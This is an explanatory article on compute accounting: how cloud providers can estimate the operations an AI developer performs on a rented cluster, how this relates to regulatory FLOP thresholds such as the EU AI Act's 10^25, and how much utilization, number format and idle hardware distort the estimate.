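# Compute accounting: estimating how much compute a customer uses on a cluster

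## Operations, accelerators and rented clusters

Compute accounting means estimating how many calculations a customer has run on a cluster of computers operated by another company, usually a cloud firm. The customer is typically an artificial intelligence (AI) developer. The estimate covers all the customer's work on the cluster, whatever its purpose, and the cloud firm can produce it from billing records and readings of its own hardware, without looking at the customer's code or data. Governments are interested in the figure because some AI rules apply only to models whose training took more than a certain amount of calculation, and the developer's word is often the only evidence of how much a model's training took.

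### Operations and speed

Compute is measured in operations (OPs). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the paper that proposed compute accounting as a tool for regulators, defines an operation as a single calculation on computer hardware, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. AI software mostly multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, and the chip carries out each matrix multiplication as a long series of multiplications and additions. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations. An operation on numbers in floating-point form, the usual way for a computer to store fractions, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The term "operation" also covers arithmetic on whole numbers.

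Throughput is the number of operations performed per second, written OP/s or FLOP/s. Multiplying throughput by time gives the total number of operations. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s can therefore perform at most 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, which has 86,400 seconds. A thousand such chips could perform 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day, as could one chip running for a thousand days. The abbreviation "FLOPS" can mean either the rate or the total, so readers have to tell which from the context.

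A chip's rated speed is its peak, and real software runs below it, mostly because parts of the chip sit idle waiting for data.

The rated speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Smaller formats are less precise, but they need less circuitry and less data movement, so the same chip can process more numbers per second. On many recent AI chips, the rated speed roughly doubles each time the format halves. If the chip in the example reaches 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, it might reach 2 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^15 with 4-bit ones, and its maximum for a day rises in proportion. A total quoted without the format can therefore be wrong by a factor of four. AI models work well with imprecise numbers, and Heim and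 colleagues note that low precision is common in AI work and helps to distinguish it from most scientific computing.

### Chips, nodes and clusters

An accelerator is a chip designed to run AI software quickly. The term covers graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images; tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for AI; and any future designs. An accelerator contains many small processors, called cores, each of which can apply the same simple calculation to a row of numbers in one step. A separate general-purpose processor (CPU) assigns work to the accelerators. Some of that work is not AI, such as graphics and scientific simulations.

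A node is a single computer in a data center, with its own processors, memory and storage, and usually several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that can work on one task together. A large training run needs fast links because it spreads its calculations over thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging intermediate results. Over a slow network, the accelerators would sit idle most of the time. The data center is the building, including its power supply and cooling, and it may house more than one cluster. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues estimated that the clusters used for the most advanced models had thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators.

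### Customers, providers and regulators

Few AI developers build such a facility themselves. They often rent instead, because the upfront cost is large and companies that run many chips pay less to run each one. The compute provider is the firm that operates the cluster and gives others access to it; the best known are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The customer is the firm that trains or runs models on the cluster. The regulator is the government body that wants to know whether a customer's activity falls under some rule. In the American proposals, the regulator is the Department of Commerce.

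A customer knows what it ran and why. The provider knows which machines it assigned to the customer and for how long, and can learn something about how heavily the customer used them. The regulator knows only what the customer and provider tell it. Heim and colleagues compare the provider to a bank, which identifies its clients and keeps records that authorities can request, and to an airline, which checks passengers before they board.

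Some companies, such as Meta and Google, are both developer and provider because they run AI work in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues count this in-house supply as compute provision, so that a firm cannot avoid a rule by declining to call itself a customer. They leave out services that sell access to a ready-made model, such as paid chatbots, where the customer does not decide what the hardware does.

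Customers can rent nodes on demand, paying for the time used in units that range from seconds to hours, or reserve capacity for days or months ahead. In both cases, to invoice correctly, the provider has to record which hardware the customer had and when.

The customer also chooses how much of the machine to control. Most cloud customers rent a virtual machine (providers say "instance"), a computer that exists in software and runs on part or all of a physical server. Underneath it, the provider runs a program called a hypervisor, which keeps customers apart and divides the hardware among them. With bare metal, the customer gets the whole server and is responsible for all the software on it, while the provider still controls the network outside. The invoice looks much the same in both cases, but the provider has less detailed data for compute accounting with bare metal, because it is hard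 to collect readings such as how busy each accelerator's cores are.

### What the chips do over a model's life

A workload is one computational task, such as training a model or serving it to users. Over the life of a model its developer runs several sorts:

- Experiments, in which researchers try out designs, algorithms and datasets, mostly at small scale.
- Pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, over and over.
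- Later training, which Heim and colleagues call "enhancement". It includes fine-tuning on a smaller dataset and reinforcement learning, where the software scores the model's outputs and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.
- Inference, which is the use of the finished model to produce answers, often with many copies running at once.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names training as the most compute-intensive part of development. That described practice in early 2024, but the hardware does not fix how compute is divided, because all four kinds of work use the same accelerators. A developer that rents 10,000 of them for a month may put the whole cluster on one training run, divide it among a dozen small ones, or use it to answer customers' questions, and at the same hourly price the invoice would be the same in each case.

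### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The best-known is 10^26 operations for a single training run, from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which has since been revoked. It would take 10,000 of the chips from the earlier example about 116 days to perform that many operations, running continuously at their full rated speed.

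The case for regulating AI by the amount of computation used to make a model starts with a comparison to the other inputs, data and algorithms. Those are easy to copy and hard to measure, whereas chips are physical objects. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, draws a similar contrast. A government can find a large cluster by the power it uses, and the owner of the chips can refuse people access to them. Sastry and colleagues add that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but a customer's use of it is harder to measure. A provider can look up the rated speed of its hardware, but it has to estimate how much of that speed a given customer used.

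Compute is also concentrated. A handful of firms dominate key steps in making advanced chips, and a small number of providers operate those chips at the scale that leading models need. Few customers can pay for that scale, so a training threshold leaves small companies, universities and individual researchers alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) counts this among the merits of such a threshold.

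*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) reports that the computing power behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The systems became far more capable over that period. Researchers have also found that the general performance of language models improves fairly predictably as developers add compute.

This last reason is the weakest, because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes obsolete. In September 2023 Semafor warned that a threshold might be out of date by the time officials agreed on it. The same article quoted Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, who called the approach "very shortsighted" as a way of dealing with harm, because facial recognition has done damage with far less compute than a large language model needs. The Institute for Law & AI accepts much of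 this criticism and concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on similar grounds, as a first step in picking out the models that deserve attention. The dispute is about how the number of operations relates to risk and where to set the threshold. It doesn't address whether anyone other than the developer can obtain that number, which is a problem wherever the threshold is set.

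### Where the idea came from

That problem first drew attention through a gap in American export controls. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to check who their customers were. In 2023 Microsoft proposed borrowing the banking practice of "know your customer" (KYC), which requires a bank to establish who its clients are before serving them. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, argued for similar schemes. By September, Semafor reported, the White House was considering a rule that would make cloud firms disclose any customer who bought more than a certain amount of computing resources, much as banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Critics replied that a careless version would amount to surveillance.

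A month later, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a detailed design. Providers would identify customers with very large usage, keep records on them and report those who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim set the threshold as a total number of operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts into operations. An hour on the chip in the earlier example is at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. They also thought rented access was easier to govern than exported hardware, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot call back a chip that has left the country.

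The March 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues moved from identifying customers to checking what they did. The researchers interviewed six commercial providers and examined the data that such firms already collect for billing and maintenance. They concluded that a provider could probably use this data to determine a workload's type, such as training or inference, and the amount of compute it consumed. They called the first task "workload classification" and introduced the name "compute accounting" for the second. They said they were offering a conceptual model and some arguments for it, not a policy ready to adopt. The earlier idea of customer checks has also moved slowly, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes KYC for large cloud customers as a proposal.

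Other writers use "compute accounting" for related things. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses it to mean a common bookkeeping standard, comparable to financial accounting rules, that would let companies track their own compute use and compare it with that of others. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers how to add up the compute used to develop a particular model and what to exclude. The resulting total can differ considerably from the totals that Heim and colleagues describe. If a developer trains one model on three providers' clusters, the principles give a single total for that model. In Heim and colleagues' sense, each provider calculates its own total, which also includes anything else the developer ran on its clusters.

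## What compute accounting measures

Heim and colleagues define compute accounting as the measurements and techniques for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a particular cluster, whether it ran one workload there or several.

Compute accounting measures all the compute a customer uses on a cluster, whatever the customer runs. A provider can therefore produce the figure without knowing where one workload stopped and the next began. In a summary table, the same researchers describe the task more narrowly, as estimating the operations that a single workload consumed. That is harder because the provider must first separate the workloads. The researchers' formal definition uses the customer's total, which is informative on its own because no single workload can exceed it.

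Compute accounting covers a customer's use of one cluster, so it excludes work the customer runs on another firm's machines. Deciding who counts as one customer, for instance when a company has several subsidiaries, is a separate problem.

Compute is consumed when the hardware performs operations. Chips that the customer reserves but leaves idle add nothing to the total. A provider with only billing records cannot see whether chips were idle, so it has to assume how busy they were.

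The definition does not include a time period. Heim and colleagues multiply the computing power of the rented cluster by the time the customer has access to it, which suggests that the period is the length of the rental. The period matters because a threshold for a training run usually has no time limit. A customer that uses 2 × 10^25 operations a month reaches a threshold of 10^26 after five months, although each monthly account shows only a fifth of that amount. An account therefore needs a start date and an end date, and anyone comparing it with a training threshold may have to add several accounts together.

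### Four checks on a customer

Compute accounting is one of four checks that Heim and colleagues think providers could carry out. They rated the feasibility of each in early 2024:

- Identity verification establishes who the customer is. They considered it likely feasible if the process is rigorous and concentrates on customers with access to large-scale compute.
- Workload classification establishes what kind of task the customer is running. They considered it likely feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference.
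- Compute accounting establishes how much compute the customer used. They considered it feasible, with several possible methods for large-scale pre-training and inference.
- Detailed workload verification establishes facts about the code or data, such as whether the customer trained on a particular dataset. They considered it impossible at the time unless the provider looked at the code or data directly. Confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to prove a fact about a program while keeping the rest secret, might change that.

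Compute accounting has the most favorable rating of the four. Billing records contain the basic data, and the researchers judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify how many machines they requested and how long they used them. Classification also uses patterns in how the machines behave, which a customer could disguise by changing its software, though this would probably make the software slower. The ratings are judgments, and the paper does not report a trial that compared providers' estimates with known totals.

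Compute accounting estimates how much compute a customer uses, while classification identifies what the compute is used for. If one customer performs 10^25 operations training a model and another performs 10^25 operations answering users' questions, accounting gives the same result for both. Classification would distinguish them, but knowing that a customer is training a model does not show whether the run is 10^23 operations or 10^26. A provider that has both can estimate how much of the total went into training.

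The size of a workload is of some interest even for inference, because more operations mean that more copies of the model are running or that each copy is running faster. Heim and colleagues argue that if a model can cause harm, the scale and speed of its use could be related to the risk.

### Available, performed and attributed compute

"How much compute a customer or a model used" can mean any of four quantities, and these can differ widely. For example, a customer might rent 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s.

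The compute available to the customer is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the chips would perform if they ran at their rated speed for the whole month. Heim and colleagues call this the "compute budget". (They also use "empirical compute budget" for an estimate from hardware measurements, so in their paper the word "budget" sometimes refers to use.)

The compute performed is lower. If the chips average 40% of their rated speed, they perform 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

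The compute performed for one workload depends on how the customer used the cluster. The paper illustrates this with three scenarios in which the same nodes are used for a single large training run, several small ones, or a deployed model. The budget is the same in all three, and so is the total compute performed if the hardware is equally busy.

Finally, compute accounting can measure the compute that a law attributes to a model, which may exclude some of the operations that the hardware performed. One common exclusion is recalculation done to save memory. During training, the software passes data forward through the model, stores the intermediate results, and then works backward to adjust the weights. Developers often save memory by discarding the intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the repetition makes up about a quarter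 of all the operations. European Union (EU) rules allow developers to exclude these repeated operations from the total.

The table applies these assumptions to the three scenarios. It assumes that the small training runs are equal in size and that each produces a separate model.

| FLOP | One large training run | Twelve small training runs | One deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to the customer | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
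| Performed in total | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Performed for one workload | 1.04 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Attributed to each model as training compute under EU rules | 7.8 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 0 |

Compute accounting estimates the quantity in the second row. With billing records alone, the provider knows the first row and has to assume a utilization to estimate the second. To estimate the third, it needs a way to separate the workloads. To estimate the fourth, it needs to know what the operations were for, which it usually doesn't.

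The gap between the compute a cluster performs and the compute that counts toward a model can decide whether a rule applies. The main EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. In the first scenario, the cluster performed more than that, but the model is below the threshold. If the developer had also used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on another cluster to generate private training data, that compute would count and bring the model to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

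### What counts as training compute in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

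The Act does not fully list the operations that count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill much of the gap. They are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In the guidelines, the "provider" is the company that releases a model, which is usually the customer in compute accounting.

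Developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Only operations that directly contributed to changing the weights count toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which is part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose. The same model can therefore have two correct figures for its training compute under the same guidelines.

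Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If the data is not public, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those for data it discarded. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate them to find the ten. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer does not have to count any of these operations, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. As written, this rule seems to let a developer reduce its figure by publishing its synthetic data.

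No rule specifically covers discarded training runs. The closest provision excludes compute that improves a model only through lessons that people learned, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. A run that the developer abandoned and deleted would seem to fall under this exclusion. If the developer instead started another run from the abandoned run's weights, the abandoned run would count, because developers must include the compute that trained any weights they reuse. This also applies when they merge several models. If the customer in the second scenario averaged the weights of its twelve small models into one, all twelve runs would count towards the new model, for a total of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

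The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that the count exclude discarded versions and branches of a model, as well as calculations repeated to save memory. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* objects to these exclusions and proposes counting all the compute a project used, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The dispute does not affect a provider's total, because a run uses the same number of operations whether the developer keeps or deletes the result.

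If the original developer continues to train its model, or pays someone else to do so, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, even after release. The developer has to keep tracking the total compute, because a model that was below the threshold at release can cross it later. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 3 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will not reach this level.

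Several other kinds of compute need not count:

- testing that doesn't improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one
- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning.

Every operation counts equally toward the legal total, whatever its number format, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much as a 16-bit one. If a developer switches to 8-bit numbers and its chips then work twice as fast, a month of training on the same chips adds twice as much.

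### Total and rate

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate throughput as well as the total number of operations, because a customer could train one model in stages at different providers and stay below a threshold at each.

Suppose that the customer in the example trains for 30 days at one provider, saves the weights, and continues training at other providers for 30 days each. Each provider counts 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. After ten providers the model has passed 10^26 FLOP, but no single provider has counted much more than a tenth of that. Even in the first month, a provider can see that the chips are performing 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a rate that would reach 10^26 FLOP in 289 days. That gives the provider a reason to ask what the customer plans to do next, although it doesn't prove that the customer is evading a rule, since the customer may have needed the cluster for only a month.

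Looking only at the rate can also lead to overestimating a customer's total compute. A customer that rents 100,000 of the same chips for four hours has access to 10^20 FLOP/s, ten times the rate in the example, but its total is at most 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both 10^25 and 10^26.

Dividing a customer's total compute for the month by the length of the month gives only the average rate. A customer that uses 60,000 chips for five days and none for the other 25 has the same average as one that uses 10,000 chips throughout. To distinguish them, the provider has to record how the rate changes over time. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for the total operations used in a training run and also used a rate, requiring companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal links.

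### Similar figures that measure something else

Compute accounting estimates how much compute a customer uses, whereas cloud cost accounting tracks what the customer spends. If two customers run identical workloads on identical chips, but one reserved its chips a year ahead at half the price, that customer spends half as much for the same compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute.

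A chip count gives the amount of hardware at one moment. A customer that keeps 10,000 accelerators busy for a month performs 30 times as many operations as one that keeps 10,000 busy for a day, but the chip count is the same for both. The count also does not distinguish old chips from new ones that may be several times faster.

Energy reporting usually covers a whole building and does not divide the energy among customers. For example, Heim and colleagues mention an EU rule that required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance for 2023, including their energy use. Even a separate meter for each customer would not directly measure the number of operations. If the provider installs chips that do twice as much work per unit of energy, the same training run uses half the electricity but the same amount of compute.

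A provider's total is most easily confused with the training compute a developer reports, because both are measured in operations (FLOP). The developer's figure covers one model, while the provider's total covers everything the customer ran. If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to answer users' questions with an older one, it would report 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the new model, while the provider's total would be 10^25 FLOP.

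The developer's figure is also an estimate. The European Commission lets developers choose their own method if, in their best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, and still be within the margin if the true figure were 1.17 × 10^25. A provider's total for the same customer could be 2 × 10^25 without contradicting the report, because the other operations could have been inference or evaluations. The total could also be as low as 5 × 10^24 if the developer had done part of the training on another cluster.

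## Estimating compute from allocation and billing records

A provider can estimate a customer's compute without taking readings from the hardware. It looks up which chips the customer had and for how long, takes the chips' rated speed from the manufacturer, and assumes a utilization, which is the share of that speed the customer's software achieved. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical approach. Their empirical approach instead uses measurements, such as readings from counters on the chips.

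### The formula

For chips of one type, the estimate is a product of four terms:

Operations = number of accelerators × rated peak speed × time allotted × utilization

The speed is in operations per second, so the time must be in seconds. Utilization is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the customer has several types of node, the provider calculates the product for each type and adds the results. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the same formula in a proposed audit of cloud providers.

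Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, for 30 days, and 1,000 of the older A100s for 60 days. With 16-bit numbers the H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and the A100 a peak of 312 trillion. At 35% utilization:

- H100s: 4,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 2,592,000 seconds × 0.35 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- A100s: 1,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 5,184,000 seconds × 0.35 = 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP

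The total is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The A100s account for a third of the chip-hours (one chip for one hour) but only 14% of the operations. A provider that counted every chip-hour as an H100-hour would get 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30% too high.

Large facilities mix hardware in this way. Alps, a Swiss national supercomputer, has A100s, two kinds of AMD accelerator and 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips on one network, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

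### Where the provider finds each term

The provider calculates the number of accelerators from the node assignment, its record of which machines it gave to which customer. This requires knowing how many accelerators each node holds. A GH200 node on Alps holds four, whereas the servers Meta used for its Llama 3 models hold eight, so 1,000 nodes can mean 4,000 accelerators or 8,000. If a customer rents part of a node, only that part counts.

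The time in the estimate comes from billing records. Rounding hardly matters for large runs, since one extra hour on a 30-day rental adds 0.14%. Reserved nodes are a bigger problem, because the provider bills for the whole reservation whether or not the customer runs anything. According to Heim and colleagues, no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage.

The rated peak comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which usually lists several speeds for the same chip. The provider has to choose the one that matches the customer's work, but a billing record doesn't contain the information needed to choose.

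For utilization, the provider has to rely on experience with similar customers or on figures that developers have published.

The network topology, a map of which nodes can communicate and how fast, helps to interpret the total. If two groups of nodes have no link between them, they can't work on the same task, so the customer's largest possible training run is smaller than the total suggests. A slow link is weaker evidence of such a limit. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cluster of eight groups with 3,072 GPUs each. Every GPU could communicate at full speed within its group, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed. Meta still trained one model on about 16,000 of the GPUs, more than five groups can hold, by arranging the work so that little data had to cross between groups.

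Providers also measure the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. If a customer trains one model on two clusters at once, the clusters have to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers, one full set of weights is 140 gigabytes. A provider can use the volume, timing and destination of such transfers as grounds to suspect that machines elsewhere are taking part in the run and that its own total covers only part of the run's compute.

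### Checking the 60,000-chip example

In one worked example, Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform the 10^26 operations that would have made a training run reportable under Executive Order 14110. They don't state the peak speed they used in this calculation.

Two of the H100's rated speeds appear in benchmarking instructions from NVIDIA: 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed, the cluster in the example would perform

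60,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.34 = 1.57 × 10^26 FLOP,

more than half as much again as the threshold. About 38,000 chips would be enough, or all 60,000 for 57 days. To get exactly 10^26 from the stated numbers, the peak would have to be about 630 trillion FLOP/s, well below either of the speeds that NVIDIA gives.

| Assumed peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Operations by 60,000 chips in 90 days at 34% | Chips needed for 10^26 in 90 days |
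|---|---|---|
| 630 (implied by the example) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 60,000 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 38,000 |
| 1,979 (8-bit) | 3.1 × 10^26 | 19,000 |

The example may include a safety margin. It also works with the 16-bit peak if utilization is 22% instead of 34%, and several recent runs suggest that 22% is realistic for a whole rental period. But a regulator that used the example to decide which customers to look at, and set the line at 60,000 chips for 90 days, would miss a customer who could cross the threshold in the same time with 40,000 chips.

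Supercomputers are a more extreme case because operators often quote their speed for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. For the GH200 chips on Alps, that speed is about 434 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total, or 40 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The same chip can perform roughly 25 times as many 16-bit operations per second, so a provider that used the quoted speed to estimate an AI customer's compute would report about 4% of the correct figure.

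### Calibrating utilization against published runs

Some developers publish both the chip-hours and the number of operations used to train a model. Dividing the operations by the number the chips could have performed in that time at their rated speed gives the average utilization. This is a useful check if the two figures come from different sources. The chip-hours come from the cluster's logs, while the operations are usually calculated from the model's design. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, two to pass the token forward through the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

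The largest run with good figures is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 in Meta's own report. In the model's documentation, Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, those hours could have yielded 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the utilization was about 35%. (The documentation also gives a total of 39.3 million hours, but this includes two smaller models. Using it by mistake would lower the result to 27%.)

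That 35% is lower than the 38% to 43% utilization that Meta reports for different stages of training. Meta's figures cover only the time the chips were training. The 35% also covers the time they spent restarting or waiting, and it may cover later fine-tuning, whose operations are not included in the 3.8 × 10^25. A provider needs the lower figure because it multiplies utilization by all the hours the customer had the chips. If the provider used 41%, Meta's figure for most of the work on 16,000 chips, it would estimate 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18% too high.

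Apertus 70B, an open language model trained on Alps, shows a wider gap. *Apertus* (2025) estimates the training at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and gives around 6 million GPU-hours for the main run. The GH200 combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, as *SuperOffload* (2025) describes, so the H100's peak is reasonable to use. Relative to that peak, utilization is 32%. The 6 million hours exclude failures, downtime and early performance problems. With these included, the developers estimate that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. A customer that reserved the chips for that long would have a utilization of 21%.

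Utilization can be much lower in smaller scientific projects. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) reports that training a set of image models on pictures of human brain tissue took 315,973 accelerator-hours on GH200 chips and 9.42 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 8% of the chips' 16-bit peak. The FLOP count leaves out minor calculations, such as rescaling numbers between the model's layers, but these are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

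Other developers publish their utilization directly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how filtering training data affects what language models learn, H100s averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s, or 56% of the peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on NVIDIA's newer B300 chip, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart. The B300 in that run has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice the H100's, but at 21% utilization it performs only about 470 trillion, compared with 400 trillion for most of Meta's run. A provider therefore can't assume that utilization measured on old hardware will carry over to new hardware. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer chip is harder to keep busy.

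| Training run | Utilization of 16-bit peak | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance models | 56% | While training |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | All reported chip-hours |
| Apertus 70B | 32% | Main run, without failures and downtime |
| Apertus 70B | 21% | Estimated 90 days, with overheads |
| Beam, pre-training | 18% | All training steps, with slow restarts |
| Brain-tissue models | 8% | Reported pre-training hours |

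A default of 35% would therefore be right for Llama 3.1 405B, but too high by a factor of almost two for Beam and four for the brain-tissue models. For the Deep Ignorance models it would be too low by more than a third. Developers are more likely to publish figures for runs they tuned carefully, so these runs are not a random sample. They are also all training runs, and a customer that mainly serves a model would need a different default because chips generating answers for users often spend more of their time waiting for data from memory.

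Utilization can also change during the development of one model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for the main training of a language model, 14% for a later phase with long documents and 8% for another phase that took about 12,000 GPU-hours. Using 21% for that last phase would overstate its operations by a factor of 2.6. The developers also used the provider's formula, multiplying GPU-hours by the peak and the utilization for each phase. They arrived at 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP and concluded that the model was far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A 2.6-fold error in a minor phase would not have changed that conclusion.

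### How far each term can be wrong

**Idle nodes.** Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, but training Llama 3.1 405B used at most about 16,000 of them. Meta owned the cluster, so it could give the rest to other teams. If a customer had reserved the whole cluster for the run and left a third of it idle, the provider's records would show 46 million chip-hours instead of 31 million. At 35% utilization, the estimate would be 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 50% more than the customer performed. This error is likely to be smaller for nodes rented on demand, because the customer saves money by returning idle ones.

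**Restarts.** In a large training run all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, including 419 unexpected ones (nearly eight a day). Most restarts were automatic, so useful training still took up more than 90% of the time. That puts the loss for a well-run cluster below 10%. In the Beam run, slow steps after restarts by themselves lowered average utilization by about a seventh.

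A restart can also make the chips repeat work. The software returns to the last saved copy of the weights and recalculates everything since then, so the hardware performs those operations twice, while the developer's count for the model includes them once. Abandoning a run creates the same kind of discrepancy on a larger scale. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team discarded its first attempt at one stage of training an 8-billion-weight model after finding that the learning rate was too high and parts of the training data were missing. By the rule of six, the completed stage, with 806 billion tokens, took about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP. Failed attempts belong in the provider's total, but they can distort the calibration. If the published chip-hours include them and the published operations don't, the calculated utilization will be too low.

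Many recent accelerators have a sparsity feature that skips multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, typically two in every group of four weights. Manufacturers quote a speed twice as high with this feature, often as the most prominent number on the data sheet. For the H100, this 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Ordinary training doesn't use the feature, because most of the weights are not zero, and developers calculate utilization from the lower, "dense" speed. A provider that multiplies 1,979 trillion FLOP/s by the 35% utilization from a published run will therefore get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

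**Number format.** The H100's dense 8-bit speed is also 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so whether that is the right peak to use depends on the customer's number format. If a customer trains in 8-bit at 35% of the 8-bit peak and the provider assumes 35% of the 16-bit peak, the estimate is half the true figure. With 4-bit numbers, it could be a quarter. These are the worst cases. The actual gain from 8-bit training is less than double because developers usually keep some calculations in 16-bit for accuracy, and moving data takes up a larger share of the time when the arithmetic is faster. This error matters more than the others because it makes the estimate too low, so a customer could go over a threshold without the provider noticing.

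To recover a speed from a utilization figure, it has to be multiplied by the same peak that the developer divided by. *Deep Ignorance* reports its 558 trillion FLOP/s both as 56% of the rated peak and as 70% of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest speed that an H100 reaches in practice when multiplying matrices. Multiplying the rated peak by 70% would overstate the speed by about a quarter.

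Developers also differ in which operations they count. *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes operations that the chips repeat to save memory, and omits some of the model's arithmetic, about 2% of the total. The chips still perform these operations, so a provider that relies on the published utilization will underestimate the compute performed, by about a quarter if the software repeats the whole forward pass. Meta avoided this recalculation in the main stage of training Llama 3.1 405B, so that run is better for calibration.

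Some effects are too small to matter, such as the 1–2% variation in Meta's training speed over the day, which happened because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

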